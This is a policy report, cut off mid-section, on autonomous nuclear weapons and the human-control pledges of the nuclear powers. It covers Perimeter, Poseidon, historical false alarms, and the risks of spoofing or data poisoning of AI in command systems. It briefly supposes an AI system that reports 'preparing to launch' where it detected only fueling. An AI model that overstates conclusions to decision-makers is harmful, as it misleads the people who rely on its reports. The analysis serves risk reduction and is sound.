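# Autonomous nuclear weapons and the case for binding self-restraint by major powers

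## What counts as an autonomous nuclear weapon

An autonomous nuclear weapon is a nuclear weapon, or a system for launching one, that can fire or choose its target without a person making that decision at the time. No state admits to having one in service. The Soviet Union came close in the 1980s with a retaliation system called Perimeter. Interest has revived because artificial intelligence (AI) can now do more to detect an attack and plan a response. The five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have all stated in some form that people will keep control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

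The policy dispute is over whether a nuclear power should go beyond a statement and bind itself never to build such a weapon, even if its rivals make no matching promise. It could do so through a statute, an international legal obligation or the physical design of its systems. Some scholars instead want the United States to build its own version of Perimeter. Others would keep human control as a policy that a later president can change, or would give up the option of building an autonomous nuclear weapon only if Russia and China did the same.

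The word "autonomous" can describe two very different functions in a nuclear weapon system. One is automated launch, where a machine controls the decision to fire. The other is guidance, where a weapon finds its own way to a target after a person has decided to fire, as long-range missiles have done since the 1950s. Automated launch is the function that could start or widen a nuclear war without anyone choosing it.

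### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject cites an estimate that the United States relies on 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, all of which have to keep working during and after an attack.

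The sequence starts with satellites and radars that look for missile launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing detection and tracking as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data and judging whether it shows a threat. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

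If the warning looks serious, it goes to the president, who joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other senior officials. Only the president can authorise nuclear use. He may ask his military advisers for their views, but they must then pass on his order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on launch authority. The Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

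*Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), written by a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, describes how crews carry out a launch order. They receive the order as a coded message and check that its codes are genuine. The message contains an unlock code, which the crew enters to arm the missiles, and a war plan number. When the crew enters that number, each missile selects the matching target from several already stored in its memory. A short stream of computer signals then fires the missile within milliseconds. Blair puts the time from order to launch at two minutes for missiles on land and twelve for those on submarines.

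So machines perform many of the tasks at the start of the chain and nearly all of them at the end, with a few people in the middle. According to Blair, not all of those people have to decide to launch. Five crews of two control a squadron of fifty Minuteman missiles. If one crew "votes" to launch and the other four are dead or don't veto it, a timer runs for at least thirty minutes and then all fifty missiles launch. The computer treats the absence of a veto as agreement, so the missiles can launch even if only two of the ten officers made a decision.

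### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control over weapons come from definitions that the Pentagon adopted in 2012 and the Arms Control Association still uses. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon needs a human operator to select each target and authorise the attack. A person *on the loop* can step in to stop the weapon but does not have to approve anything. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop an attack. The nuclear powers have not agreed on common definitions.

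These terms fit a nuclear weapon slightly awkwardly, since the decision to go to war and the choice of target may be made by different people, years apart. In the Minuteman squadron, the crew that votes is in the loop and the remaining crews are on it. *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (Greene, 2023) offers a more useful scale for the most autonomous weapons. At the top is a weapon that identifies its own targets and fires on them without human approval. One step down is a weapon that fires by itself at a target a human has already locked in. Greene knew of no real example of either, but he imagined North Korean missiles that become free to fire when their sensors detect the seismic shock of an attack.

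An ordinary ballistic missile is far from the autonomous end of the spectrum, although nobody steers it after launch and nobody can call it back. People chose its target beforehand, and a person ordered the launch. The missile only looks up its target in a list. If that counted as autonomy, the term would cover most of the world's strategic arsenals and be too broad to be useful.

AI that drafts strike options is harder to classify. Formally it is decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or recommends but doesn't order a launch, and the president remains in the loop. But when the president has less than ten minutes to decide, whoever writes the list of options has a lot of influence over the outcome. Human planners had this influence during the Cold War. By Blair's account, planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, assigned so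 many critical targets to vulnerable missiles that a president who waited for the first warheads to land would have wrecked his own war plan. They also kept civilian officials from inspecting the book of options that the president would use. General Lee Butler, a former commander of those forces, said that the arrangement was "structured to drive the president invariably" towards firing before the first enemy warhead arrived. Every president in those decades was in the loop by the Pentagon's definition. An AI system that ranked options badly could narrow the choice in the same way, though probably less by design, and the president would still be in the loop by that definition.

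A nuclear-armed aircraft without a crew could fall almost anywhere on the scale. If it flies to a target that a commander has chosen, and a person has to send a release code before the weapon drops, it is a remote-controlled bomber. If it circles over enemy territory looking for mobile missile launchers and attacks the ones it finds, no person chooses the individual targets, even though a president ordered it into the air. On American bombers during the Cold War, a coded switch in the cockpit controlled the bomb bay, which gave the crew a late chance to go through with the attack or hold back. Without a crew, that step depends on a radio signal that an enemy will try to jam. An aircraft that turns for home when it loses the signal is a very different weapon from one that continues to its target, though the two might look identical on the runway.

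Poseidon is a Russian underwater drone with a nuclear reactor for propulsion and a nuclear warhead. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, calls it an autonomous torpedo and reports a length of 24 metres, a supposed range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. In late October 2025 President Vladimir Putin claimed a successful test, in which a submarine launched the drone and its reactor then started and ran for a time. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines meant to carry it (reportedly six at a time), put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs. Poseidon is not yet in service. Testing continues, probably from another submarine, the *Belgorod*, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix that relays interviews from the Russian newspaper Izvestia.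 The navy may receive the *Khabarovsk* in the next year or two, and experts guess that the first drones will go on combat duty before 2030.

One of the Izvestia experts, Dmitry Boltenkov, said that Poseidon could sit motionless in the ocean and start its mission when it receives a signal. If that is right, somebody has to send the signal, and the drone only travels on its own. On the public evidence, that makes Poseidon an autonomous delivery vehicle with a human-ordered launch. There is no public evidence of how the drone would behave if all signals from Russia stopped while it was waiting on the seabed. It would presumably keep waiting. If it were set to attack instead, it would be an underwater automated launch system, and nobody outside the programme could easily tell the difference.

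### Perimeter

In the 1970s, Soviet engineers set out to answer this same question of what a weapon should do when leaders stop communicating.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. This requires surviving missiles, someone with authority who lives long enough to give the order, and a working communications link to carry it. An attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces is called a decapitation, and Blair argued that both superpowers were highly vulnerable to one during the Cold War. Missiles from Soviet submarines off the American coast could reach Washington in about six minutes, so the city could have been destroyed before anyone reached the president.

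One response, which both sides adopted, was launch on warning: firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. The United States also gave some generals and admirals authority in advance to order retaliation if they lost contact with the president. Soviet leaders would not delegate launch authority this way, because it went against the habits of a state run from the top. Their normal procedure also used automation to help prevent a launch, and it constrained even the leader. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a reference book on Russia's arsenal, the supreme commander could send a launch order only once the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, when no such signal would exist, he and the defence minister had to order staff to generate one by hand.

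All this left a gap if the man at the top was dead, and Perimeter was meant to fill it. The fullest public description of how it works comes from Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article in Wired magazine based largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped build the system. With some details from elsewhere, it goes like this:

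1. In normal times the system lies mostly dormant. In a crisis, a high official switches it on. According to the reference chapter, the supreme commander must also have given permission in advance for this kind of retaliation.
2. A network of sensors then watches for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether any communication links to the General Staff, the top military headquarters, still work. If they do, and somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour passes with no further sign of attack, it shuts itself down, on the assumption that someone alive can still give orders.
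4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, skipping the normal chain of command. That could be a minister or a junior officer in his twenties.
5. If that person goes ahead, command rockets take off from hardened silos. They carry radio transmitters, and for 20 to 50 minutes, by the chapter's figures, they broadcast the launch order and unlock codes over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then fire even if their own crews are dead.

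The United States had most of the same parts. It kept airborne command posts in flight for three decades, and it had its own command rockets, for which missile crews had to record the launch order in their own voices. But it never combined these with sensors into a single system, which Thompson attributes to American planners' fear of an accident.

### Where the accounts of Perimeter disagree

The dates are easy to reconcile. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the newspaper article that first made the system widely known, that Soviet designers devised it in the 1970s and that American intelligence unknowingly watched an exercise of it on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket then relayed the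 order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew out of its silo towards Kamchatka. Thompson and Yarynich write that the system came online in 1985, as does Beudot in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. A full test in late 1984 followed by active duty in 1985 would fit all these accounts.

Sources disagree mainly about how much Perimeter left for a human to do. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team at the radio station performs "certain mechanical procedures", while everything else is "totally automated", so the system detects the explosions and broken communication links and generates the order to fire. More than twenty years later, he still wrote that the Soviets had "automated retaliation". Yarynich, however, told Thompson that the high command had considered several designs that needed no human and rejected all of them. He said the people in Perimeter's bunker *can*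 launch, and asked for the word "can" to be underlined. In his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman also writes that the last step was left to duty officers underground.

The reference chapter helps explain how both stories could have spread. Under the original plan, once activated, Perimeter would have launched its rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The military dropped this version, apparently because of the risk that nobody would manage to stop it, and by all indications never deployed it. A human now has to order the rocket launch, but what follows is still largely automatic, which may be what Blair had in mind when he wrote that the system could bypass commanders in the field altogether. Popular accounts have mostly kept the fully automatic version. In 2020, The Moscow Times was still describing a system that "would automatically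 trigger" missile launches.

The version of Perimeter that includes a human decision looks more likely. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also takes that view and calls the system "semi-autonomous". But the evidence is less solid than the number of retellings suggests, because it comes from a handful of people, at least one of whom was proud of what he had built. According to the reference chapter, almost no information on the Russian command system is public, and the chapter's main sources include Blair's and Yarynich's own publications. Thompson also relied on Yarynich, though he found two other former Soviet insiders, a space official and a defence adviser, who confirmed that the system existed. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had confirmed key details.

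Even if we accept Yarynich's account, it isn't clear how free the officer in the bunker would be to decide. Thompson pointed out to him that the officer would be alone underground, with sensors indicating that his country had been destroyed, and that soldiers train to follow checklists. Yarynich said he didn't know whether he himself would press the button.

Accounts differ on how active the system still is. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to keep it on combat alert. The reference chapter, whose notes on the subject go up to 1997, describes a backup communication channel in current use, with newer rockets based on the SS-25 missile. Yarynich said in 2009 that the system was in place and that engineers kept upgrading it, while Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was on lower alert than before. Pavel Podvig, an expert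 on Russian forces, called it "just another cog in the machine". Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it "may still be active in some form". The command rockets, at least, have probably survived as a backup way to send an order. It is unclear whether anyone would still switch on the sensors and leave the decision to the people in a bunker.

### The definition, and what it leaves open

In this report, an autonomous nuclear weapon means a nuclear weapon or launch system that, once switched on, can fire or choose a target without a further human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly define automated nuclear use as a computer system that could launch by itself after someone has turned it on, but the definition here also covers weapons that choose their own targets. The word "further" is needed because a person always decides to switch the system on, but does so hours or days earlier, without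 knowing what the sensors will later detect. The rejected design for Perimeter was an autonomous nuclear weapon by this definition, but a Minuteman missile is not, nor is software that drafts options for a president.

The definition is weakest on what counts as a decision. Perimeter as built falls outside it if the bunker crew could refuse, and inside it if they were there only to turn keys in the right order, as Blair's article suggests. Inspecting the hardware would not settle which, because the difference lies in the crew's orders and training. The Minuteman timer has a milder form of the same problem, since it needs two people to act and up to eight others to do nothing. A legal ban would have to specify whether failing to object counts as a human decision. It would also have to cover what a drone or an uncrewed bomber does after losing contact with its commanders, which may depend on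 a single line of code that its owner can change overnight.

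## Why these weapons are treated as a separate catastrophic risk

A detailed ban on these weapons would be hard to write, so singling them out requires a good reason. Nuclear weapons are dangerous without AI, and conventional automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. The argument is that combining the two removes the safeguards that have worked so far. One wrongful launch could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo it. A machine that fires by itself leaves people no time to catch the mistake. Its designers have almost no real attacks to train or test it on. An attacker can feed it false data or break into it. If two rivals each have one, the machines can react to each other faster than either government can follow.

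### One error, and no time to catch it

In 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, point out that people were in the loop both times but didn't fully understand the system they were supposed to control. The Army could investigate and change its procedures afterwards, but a wrongful nuclear launch might leave nobody able to do so, because the other side would probably retaliate.

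Most steps short of a launch are reversible. Bomber crews can start their engines and then shut them down, and a command aircraft can take off and land. The American warning system of the Cold War relied on this. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes that system. Two US senators wrote it after a series of false alarms at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. When a sensor picked up something odd, duty officers held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a "missile attack conference" would include the president.

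From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, by the senators' count, and had never held a missile attack conference. An automated launch system would have to correctly dismiss every one of those false detections without human help.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, radar sites reported no attack, and it took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm one either.

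NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Congress's auditors also concluded in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered the live system. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

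The false alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that composed them had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

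NORAD's screens received their data by another route and showed no attack, and its staff could not see the data NORAD was sending out. Strategic Air Command's duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines while colleagues called NORAD. Within minutes, staff at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different posts showed different attacks.

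The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening.

Engineers then installed an automatic interrupt to stop the same error from spreading. Three days later, NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when the false missile warnings reappeared. The interrupt failed to stop them, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system".

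During one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because of the hour and because 2,200 contains only 2s and 0s, though 250 doesn't fit that pattern.

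Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker crew that checked such warnings. They tested the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they could see no missiles in the satellite's visual picture. Petrov reported the alarm as false. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that the new satellite system was unreliable.

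The probable cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the sun and an American missile field in Montana had lined up, as they could near the equinox. High clouds could then reflect sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to cut out natural background light, but in this rare alignment that angle let the reflected sunlight in.

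Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the popular story that Petrov saved the world exaggerated. The first alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, where officers would probably have recognised it as false without him. If they hadn't, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig admits that the record is thin and comes mostly from memoirs and interviews. If he is right, a rule about when to fire protected the world at least as much as Petrov did.

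The last of the four alarms came on 25 January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice, but the radar operators had apparently not received it. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the same site and flew like an American submarine-launched missile. Russian planners feared that an attack might open with a single high-altitude explosion to blind their radars. Officers at the warning station soon saw from the rocket's trajectory that it wasn't coming towards Russia.

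A day later, President Boris Yeltsin claimed to have consulted his commanders through his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) sets out the conflicting accounts. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig rated the danger three out of ten and found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day.

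People caught all four errors, but a program could have caught some of them. The United States already requires two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, to confirm an attack. A machine that followed this rule would have ignored the 1979 and 1980 alarms, and probably the 1983 alarm.

It is much harder to write rules for errors that have not happened yet. In June 1980, engineers wrote a rule for a fault they had just seen, and it failed within three days. Petrov's reasoning would also make a poor rule. A machine that ignored small apparent attacks would have been right in 1983 and 1995, but would also have ignored the single blinding strike that Russian planners feared.

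### Training data, deception and chain reactions

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false. A program that learned only from this record would learn that attacks never happen. Its designers would have to add simulated attacks, but simulations have caused false alarms, as in November 1979. In March 1980, an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly and sent out test data as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), though the test team noticed at once.

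Podvig describes a worse Soviet case from January 1978. The commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China. An army command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

Simulations also include only the conditions their designers think of, and nobody had thought of the clouds over Montana. Newer AI may make adequate testing harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume they can adequately test a system before using it.

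The argument about attackers has less evidence. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that an adversary could corrupt the data behind an AI system, and that AI gives hackers more ways into nuclear command and control. Depp and Scharre worry about spoofing, where an attacker feeds a system false signals. They raise the possibility of using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, so that one trick would be less likely to fool both. None of the three cites a case of anyone hacking a launch system, and no attacker played a part in the four alarms.

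A nuclear rival would also have little reason to trick a machine into firing at it, and would more likely try to stop the machine from firing. The danger is greater from a third party that wants two nuclear powers to fight. Such an attack would be harder to detect than the false alarm caused by a broken chip in June 1980. The displays contradicted each other then, which revealed the error, but a competent attacker would try to make them agree.

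Two automated systems could also escalate a false alarm by reacting to each other. Suppose a false reading leads one country's system to put bombers and command aircraft on alert. The other country's system detects this and readies missiles. The first system then detects real preparations, which seem to confirm the false reading.

Journalists asked the Pentagon about such a "chain reaction" in 1980, and an official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. So far only the first half of that chain reaction has happened. American forces went on alert in November 1979, but the National Security Archive found it unclear whether the Soviets noticed before they read about it in the press. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent a complaint five days after the alert.

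The usual analogy is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss, all within roughly half an hour. US regulators found that a large fund used a program that sold futures contracts faster as trading volume rose. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster still. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped break the loop, and exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

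The crash shows that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence of how nuclear weapons would behave, because trading programs react to each other thousands of times a day and launch systems would rarely do so. But nuclear rivals have no equivalent of an exchange that can pause trading, and nobody could cancel a launch afterwards as an exchange can cancel trades.

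### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how much the risk depends on design. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk of any real system. Four alarms in the 17 years from 1979 to 1995 is about 0.24 a year. Suppose an automated launch system is switched on all the time, and its checks let through 5% of such alarms. If alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is:

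1 − e^(−alarms per year × share let through × years)

Over ten years, 0.24 × 0.05 × 10 gives 0.12 expected wrongful launches, or about an 11% chance of at least one. If the system also has to confirm nuclear explosions on its own territory, and only 0.1% of alarms get through, the chance falls to about 0.24% per decade.

The second system may have no better software than the first, but it is safer because it requires evidence that is much harder to produce by accident. Designers could try to reach 0.1% with better software alone, but they could hardly prove that they had succeeded. To give them 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.1%, the system would have to reject about 3,000 realistic false alarms in a row. At 0.24 false alarms a year, that would take about 12,500 years.

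Waiting means that an attack would destroy many missiles before they could be fired. Soviet planners accepted this. In a document Podvig cites, they assumed that only about 15% of their mobile launchers would survive, and that those could still hit 80 targets in the United States. Perimeter's sensors were also designed to detect explosions. Even so, a probability of 0.24% per decade would probably not have satisfied Soviet designers, who wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

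All the inputs are uncertain. The four alarms are the famous ones, and there were many others. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that equipment errors might produce false data two or three times a year, though it had kept no records. At 2.5 alarms a year, the 5% system has a 71% chance of a wrongful launch per decade. That is probably too pessimistic, because many of the extra alarms would have been easier to reject. Someone who agrees with Podvig about 1983 and 1995 might count only the two American alarms, which would lower the risk per decade from 11% to about 6%.

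Alarms don't arrive at a steady rate either. GAO listed five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, although one followed a real Soviet missile exercise. A system like Perimeter, switched on only in a crisis, would be exposed for less time. If it were on for one month per decade, the 11% would fall to 0.1%. But a crisis is when an odd radar reading would be most believable, and when an attacker would have most to gain from faking one. Nobody has measured the 5% or the 0.1%, so the comparison between the two designs is more useful than either result.

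### Is the category really distinct?

Software can change how likely a nuclear disaster is, although a sceptic could rightly say that the bomb is equally destructive whatever gives the order to use it. The sceptic's point does narrow the category, because it leaves little reason to worry about how a missile steers after a person has fired it.

Depp and Scharre note that sending out a nuclear-armed drone that can return to base may only be a signal or a precaution, whereas launching a missile is a decision to strike. A drone can also lose its radio link without enemy jamming. In 2017 a small US Army drone lost contact with its operators in Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

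Human crews also make mistakes. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, one of them obeyed and the others recognised the mistake. That is an error rate of about 3%, which isn't obviously better than a good machine's. But the crews judged the order separately, so one crew's mistake did not spread to the others. If all thirty centres had run the same program, they would probably all have obeyed or all have refused.

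Human checking may also get worse as the machines improve. Podvig thinks it helped that Soviet operators expected their equipment to fail. People who trust their software more may check it less, a tendency known as automation bias. This objection shows that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't narrow the category.

Launch on warning is a more serious problem for the argument. If a president has only minutes to decide, and the whole procedure pushes him towards firing, removing him may not change much. Minutes were enough to catch the false alarm in June 1980, but the rule about when to fire can still matter more than who applies it. If people operating under launch on warning launched on 1% of false alarms, the same calculation would put the chance of a wrongful launch at about 2.4% per decade, ten times that of the machine that waits for explosions.

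The false-alarm argument is strongest against machines that would launch on warning and much weaker against those that wait for explosions. A machine that waits could still mistake an accident or a terrorist bomb for the start of a war. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion. A machine would have that option only if its designers had thought of it. Russia may also no longer wait for explosions. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, although Podvig doubts that its basic procedures have changed.

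The last objection is that AI decision support matters more than full autonomy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are a lower priority for the Pentagon for now, while it adopts AI for planning and intelligence analysis and has used it in operations in Iran. Kimball (2026) expects in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI will leave commanders less time for judgement and give them prepared lists of responses.

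Depp and Scharre give an example of how this could go wrong. An AI system detects that an enemy is fueling a missile. It could report "fueling", which describes what it detected and might lead an analyst to look for more information. But it could instead report "preparing to launch", a conclusion that may be wrong and could reach a president who has less than ten minutes to decide.

This objection is probably right about where most of the risk from AI lies for the next few years. A ban on autonomous launch would not prevent misleading reports, but it would still require a person to decide how to respond to them, which is a real but fairly modest safeguard.

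## What the nuclear powers have promised and how far it binds them

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons. Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, has made no such statement. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that threatens an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. The seven statements differ in what they cover, and nearly all of them are lines in speeches or policy papers that a government can drop at will. The United States has also put the principle into an act of Congress, but the provision does not prohibit anything.

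### What each state has said

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the main nuclear states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect a crisis. Most of the pledges came in the next five years. The table gives the main wording for each state. The Arms Control Association collected the first seven entries.

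| State | Main wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 |
| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | "human control and involvement" in actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 |
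| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role", with "strict oversight" by the top leadership | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, 2026 (unofficial translation) |
| China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation with the US, November 2024 |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
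| Pakistan | Human control over nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports" | Submission to the United Nations |
| North Korea | A nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system | Law on nuclear forces, September 2022 |
| Israel | None | None |

The American pledge has survived a change of president. The second Trump administration does not plan to write its own posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. But in May 2026 it repeated the promise in its report to the review conference, which the treaty's members hold about every five years. The new version leaves out the words "all actions critical to". That could widen the promise, since officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical, or it could just be tidier drafting. France's report to the same conference referred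 to the joint paper of 2022.

American officials have not always insisted on the wording. In February 2023 they put the joint paper's sentence into a declaration on military AI that they wanted other countries to join, but they dropped it from the final version, published that November. The sentence reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed.

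Russia has made statements about human control over weapons with AI, so the claim in some 2026 papers that it has made no pledge is out of date. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that it considered such control "an important constraint", without singling out nuclear weapons. Its 2026 report does address nuclear weapons specifically, but it is the weakest of the statements from the five recognised nuclear powers, because it describes what Russia already does and promises nothing about the future. People could play "a decisive role", as the report puts it, in nuclear weapons generally while a machine made the last decision to fire. Russia has also objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The objection is accurate, but it also suits Russia, which may still have Perimeter.

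China joined the 2024 statement after months of reported reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In March 2024 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries should keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) called this helpful but not sufficient. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 uses similar wording and adds that people must take "the ultimate responsibility". Both Chinese passages are about what states in general should do, and neither mentions nuclear weapons.

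It is unclear whether China or the United States has taken any steps to carry out the 2024 statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The two countries have kept talking, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

In November, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would include nuclear strikes and cover more than the 2024 statement. But being "involved" requires less than having "control", and a Treasury secretary's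 spoken summary is a weak basis for a commitment about nuclear weapons.

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace" in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts as the declaration's other main subjects, but not AI.

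India's sentence is the shortest and in one way the broadest, since "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include decisions to move or arm them. Pakistan supports the principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" it, but its submission makes no direct promise about its own weapons. Pakistan's endorsement of the South Korean blueprint comes closer to such a promise.

North Korea's law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces and says that if a hostile attack endangers the command system, a strike will follow automatically under a plan "decided in advance". Officers could carry this out without a machine if they had standing orders to fire on losing contact with Kim, much like the American generals who held advance authority during the Cold War. Foreign governments can't tell which arrangement North Korea has. The threat may work either way, because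 its purpose is to convince them that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

Israel has long said that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. It could hardly promise to keep people in control of such weapons without admitting that it has them.

### What the words cover

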